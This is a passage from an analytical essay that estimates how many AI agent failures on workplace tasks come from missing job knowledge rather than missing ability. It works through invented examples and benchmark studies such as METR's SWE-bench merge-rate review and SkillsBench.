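Missing knowledge and missing ability often occur together. An unusual job, such as a customs form the firm files once a year, may have no written procedure and may resemble little in the model's training. The next table keeps the invented totals of 30 tasks lacking knowledge and 20 lacking ability, and changes only how many lack both.

| Tasks lacking both | Total failures | Failures with knowledge missing | Failures that knowledge alone rescues |
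|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50 | 60% | 60% |
| 6 (independent) | 44 | 68% | 55% |
| 12 | 38 | 79% | 47% |
| 20 | 30 | 100% | 33% |

As the overlap grows, the two percentages move in opposite directions. In the last row, an annotator would find missing information in every failed record, but supplying it would fix only a third of the failures.

Most office work also consists of linked steps. Suppose a month-end report has five, and at each one the agent has a 70% chance of having the knowledge and an 80% chance of having the ability. It completes the report 0.56⁵ = 5.5% of the time. With all the knowledge it would succeed 0.8⁵ = 33% of the time, so r is 29%, although knowledge is missing somewhere in 88% of the failures. With ten steps r is only 10%. Under less harsh odds, with knowledge and ability each present in 95% of steps, r would be 49% for a single step and 37% for ten. Real agents also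 repair many of their own mistakes, as Qi and colleagues found, so multiplying the steps together is too pessimistic.

*On Jaggedness* (Coey, 2026) uses the same multiplication to show what an employer gains by dividing the work. If a person can take over any step, each step goes to whoever does it better. Suppose the agent succeeds 95% of the time on each of four steps and 50% of the time on the fifth. It then completes the whole job 41% of the time. If a colleague who is right 95% of the time does the fifth step, success rises to 77%, and about 62% of the failures disappear. An agent could learn from experience which step to hand over, without getting better at any of the steps. Whether this counts as a fix depends on how the employer feels about a person still doing one of the five steps. Coey adds that some jobs are too messy to divide, so the employer must give the whole job to either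 the agent or a person.

### How the choice of tasks biases the estimate

A benchmark that puts everything the agent needs into the prompt can't reveal a knowledge gap. In the invented example, k would be 1 on such a benchmark. The agent would succeed at 80 tasks and fail 20, and supplying knowledge would rescue none of the failures, so r would be 0%. If the benchmark were built entirely on made-up rules, the agent would fail all 100 tasks without the rules and succeed at 80 with them, so r would be 80%. The same agent therefore gets an r of 0%, 55% or 80%, depending on which tasks the benchmark contains.

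Many of the best-known tests of AI at work are closer to the self-contained extreme. *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) describes 1,320 tasks that OpenAI commissioned from experienced professionals in 44 occupations. Each prompt gives the full context, and the researchers excluded tasks that depend on extensive tacit knowledge, a company's own software or talking to other people. They also tested GPT-5 on shorter prompts, averaging 42% of the original length, that omitted where to find data in the files and how to approach the problem. GPT-5 did worse on these, mainly because it struggled to work out the context. Employers' requests are often more like the shorter prompts.

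METR's tests of how long a task AI systems can complete have the same bias. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West et al., 2025) defines context as information that experienced employees use, but that the task description omits and most outside experts don't have. For example, the maintainer of a software package remembers similar bugs, knows the code well and can judge whether the organisation would prefer a quick patch or a thorough repair. METR's tasks require little of this context. METR bases the length of each task on how long skilled professionals take to complete it, but according to *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, these professionals have much less context than people doing equivalent work in their own jobs. METR compares them to new hires or freelance contractors.

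Kwa and colleagues also tested how much the missing context affects people's work, using five issues from one of METR's code repositories. Contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the repository's maintainers. One issue, a crash caused by a missing file, took a maintainer 5 minutes and a contractor 81, and both solutions earned full marks. Another took a maintainer 20 minutes and a contractor 113, and the contractor's solution still needed changes before anyone could use it. The AI agents did about as well as the contractors' times predicted, but worse than the maintainers' times did.

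Five issues is a very small sample, and a slow contractor isn't failing. But if the ratio held, a task METR rates at 16 hours would take an insider one to three hours. Much of the difference between a contractor and a maintainer is knowledge the maintainer gained on the job. METR's measurements are therefore weak evidence of how often an agent fails for lack of such knowledge, because the people it is compared with lack it too.

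tuesdaybornwhale, in *Two red-team critiques of METR's research on long tasks*, argues that METR should replace its largest set of tasks with one that requires as much context as an average programming job, timed by people who have that context. Epoch AI makes a similar point about real work, which comes in bundles that are hard to separate. Tasks from real repositories don't automatically solve the problem. METR (2025) worried that the descriptions of such issues might be too brief for an agent working alone. OpenAI notes that they often grew out of long exchanges between maintainers and contributors, so the description, the code and the tests may not match.

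Task difficulty introduces another bias. In a post on the limits of its method, METR (2026) explains that, like most benchmark developers, it mostly writes tasks that models can't do yet but may manage within a year or two. This favours tasks that demand more ability than current models have. Paying an £18,400 invoice would never qualify, because any model can do it once it knows the rule about two approvals. METR also reports that the tasks models can complete are 40 to 100 times shorter in visual computer use than in software, partly because of poor perception. An estimate based on coding would therefore be a poor guide to an agent that works from screenshots.

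A fairer sample would come from a log of the tasks people give agents. Morris and colleagues suggest this as one basis for measuring jaggedness, alongside lists of cognitive abilities or practical skills, but they warn that the mix of tasks will change as people adopt AI. A log also leaves out tasks that people don't give to agents because they expect the agents to fail.

### A stepwise method

An employer could estimate the share for one job as follows:

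1. Take tasks from the job in the proportions in which they arise, and have the person who normally accepts the work judge the results. Run every task several times at each stage, not only the failures.
2. Supply the missing information about the job and run the tasks again.
3. Keep that information in place, fine-tune the model on other tasks of the same kind, and run the tasks again.
4. Allow workarounds, such as running code, reasoning for longer, using a text interface or handing a step to a colleague.
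5. Count the failures that remain.

In the invented example, step 2 rescues 24 of the 44 failures. Suppose fine-tuning fixes 8 of the other 20, workarounds fix 7, and 5 remain. The total rescued is 55% with the information alone, 73% after fine-tuning and 89% after the workarounds. A company that can't change the weights would skip step 3 and rescue between 70% and 89%, depending on how many of the 8 failures that fine-tuning fixes also have a workaround.

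The order of the remedies affects how many failures each one is credited with fixing. Repairing the agent's ability first would fix only 14 failures, and supplying the information would then fix the remaining 30, or 68%. The six failures with two causes always count towards the second remedy. The order doesn't matter to an employer who will use both remedies, but anyone comparing two published percentages should check it.

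Step 2 can also show where the information gets lost. *Know It, Act on It* (2026) examines 722 cases in which an agent with a memory system could state a user's preference when asked but didn't act on it. The researchers first put the relevant passage from an earlier conversation into the agent's context. If the agent then succeeded, its memory system had failed to retrieve the passage. If it still failed, they stated the preference outright, for example that the user has a pollen allergy. If it succeeded this time, it had failed to extract the preference from the conversation. The paper attributes the remaining failures to inherent limits of the language model. The test can't establish that, because training might fix those failures, and step 3 would show whether it does.

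General reminders should go in a separate file from facts about the job, because they may fix a different kind of failure. Patwardhan and colleagues added a prompt telling GPT-5 to convert its finished documents into images and inspect them. It then did so in 97% of attempts, up from 15%. The prompt eliminated the black squares that had spoiled over half of its PDFs and reduced serious formatting errors in its slides from 86% to 64%. The share of comparisons in which experts preferred its work to a professional's rose by 5 percentage points. The model already had the tools to check its work, so the prompt made up for part of a gap in its training and added no knowledge of the job.

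Workarounds can help a lot, but some kinds of reasoning have no known procedure that could be written down. In *AI4AI at Test-Time* (2026), a stronger model built harnesses for a weaker one, which greatly improved the weaker model's results on puzzles about what people know and believe. Most of the remaining errors were in stories involving deception and several layers of belief, such as what Anna thinks Ben believes about her, and in working out people's goals from their actions.

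Each of these steps measures how many failures perfect help could remove, with experts choosing the information and training examples. An agent that has to learn for itself will usually remove fewer. In the Continual Learning Exam, for instance, a second attempt with a hint fixed only about an eighth of the failures at the first level.

### An estimate for SkillsBench

Published results for SkillsBench cover only step 2. There, r ranged from 15.5% to 38.7% among the eight combinations of model and harness that did best with the experts' files. Li and colleagues didn't fine-tune any model on the failures that remained.

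The fine-tuning results on chart legends can serve as a rough substitute. Training aimed at the weak spots removed between an eighth and a third of the failures there. If it removed the same share of the remaining SkillsBench failures, learning on the job could remove between 26% and 59% of all failures. This estimate assumes that a result from a small model reading charts carries over to large models doing specialist work, which is doubtful. It also assumes that workarounds would remove no further failures, since the agents could already run code.

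SkillsBench excluded tasks where the files didn't help, which probably makes the lower figures too high. If it had kept one such task for every four in the final set, and agents had failed those tasks as often as the others, the average r of 25.5% would have been about 20%. But an employer could correct or remove the files that made agents do worse, which would raise r.

### An estimate for software developers

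Software development has the best evidence of any occupation, because METR (2026) compared a benchmark with the judgement of people who do the job. The benchmark, SWE-bench Verified, consists of real issues from open-source projects, with tests that check whether a code change resolves them. METR asked four maintainers from three of the projects whether they would merge the agents' changes, meaning accept them into the main version of the code. The maintainers reviewed 296 changes without knowing whether a person or an AI had written them. The changes came from five models released between mid-2024 and September 2025, which had attempted 95 issues.

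The maintainers also reviewed 47 changes that people had written and the projects had merged long before. They accepted only 68% of these, which shows how much their decisions varied, so METR divided every model's merge rate by 0.68. The adjusted merge rate was on average 24 percentage points lower than the share of the models' changes that passed the tests, which means the maintainers would have rejected nearly half of the changes that passed.

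Their reasons included wordy code that ignored the project's standards, damage to other parts of the program, and failure to solve the problem at all. The first looks like something a new colleague would learn to avoid after a few weeks of code review. METR thinks better prompting could probably resolve many such problems, and points out that the agents had one attempt and no feedback, while human developers usually revise their work. But some of the poor style probably comes from gaps in training, because GPT-5 had substantially more trouble with code quality than Anthropic's models did, although all of them could read the same code.

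On average, the five models passed the tests on 56 of every 100 issues. So 44 failed the tests, another 24 passed but would not have been merged, and there were 68 failures in all. A range for how many of these job information could fix needs two assumptions:

- **Rejected after passing the tests.** METR shows the mix of reasons only as a chart, so assume that information about the project would fix between a quarter and three quarters of the 24. That is 6 to 18 failures.
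- **Failed the tests.** At the low end, assume that information fixes none, because the agent can already read the code and the issue. At the high end, use the 19% from SkillsBench's software engineering tasks, which is about 8 failures.

Together these give 6 to 26 of the 68 failures, or 9% to 39%. The range covers only failures that more information could fix, because no published study fine-tunes a model on the rejected changes or tests workarounds for them.

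The range is probably too low for the whole occupation. The issues in SWE-bench Verified are small (the human solutions in METR's sample averaged about 17 changed lines), and each comes with a written description. Developers also decide what to build, ask colleagues what a request means and remember why someone wrote code the way they did. These tasks depend more on context, so an agent would lack knowledge more often. It might also lack ability more often, and failures that involve both would hold r down.

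### How the range has moved as models improved

In the two-part example, the share r rises as models become more capable. If ability goes from 80% to 95% of tasks while knowledge stays at 70%, r rises from 55% to 85%. The number of tasks fixed by supplying the missing information also rises, from 24 to about 28 per 100, because a more able agent can use what it learns on more tasks. If training instead gives models more of the knowledge in advance, r falls. With knowledge at 90% and ability at 80%, it is 29%.

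METR's study suggests a rise in this share for software developers. In its fitted trends, the merge rate improves 9.6 points a year more slowly than the test score. Combining these trends with the assumptions above gives separate ranges for the oldest and newest models in the study. Figures are per 100 issues, except for the percentages in the last column.

| Model | Failed the tests | Passed but rejected (from the trend) | Total failures | Share that information could fix |
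|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet (June 2024) | 68 | 17 | 85 | 5–30% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 (September 2025) | 34 | 29 | 62 | 11–45% |

The totals don't always match the sum of the two columns because of rounding. Test failures halved, so problems that only a maintainer would notice made up a larger share of those that remained.

This trend is weak evidence. The difference in growth rates is significant only at the 10% level, and it shrinks to 4.1 points a year, with a standard error of 12.1, when METR includes only models that were the best available at their release. The reasons for rejection also didn't change steadily. From Claude 3.7 Sonnet to Claude Opus 4, many issues moved from failing the tests to failing only on code quality, and Sonnet 4.5 then mainly improved code quality. The straight line may therefore overstate how many of Sonnet 4.5's changes the maintainers rejected.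 METR's study includes no model released after September 2025.

On SkillsBench, the share of failures removed (r) shows no clear trend. According to *SoK* (2026), a survey of agent skills, skills raised average success from 24.3% to 40.6% across seven combinations of model and harness in the first edition. The gain in percentage points was almost the same in the later edition, but r rose from about 21% to 25% because the agents started with fewer failures. The tasks and models also changed between editions. Results for successive models in the same harness, OpenHands, are mixed. MiniMax's r rose from 20.5% with M2.7 to 33.2% with M3, while Claude Opus's fell from 19.1% with 4.7 to 15.5% with 4.8.

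When neither model had the files, Opus 4.8 did better than its predecessor. It also gained less from having them, as one would expect if its training had already covered some of the procedures they contain. Training won't cover one firm's payment limits, so failures caused by missing facts like these should persist longest as models improve.
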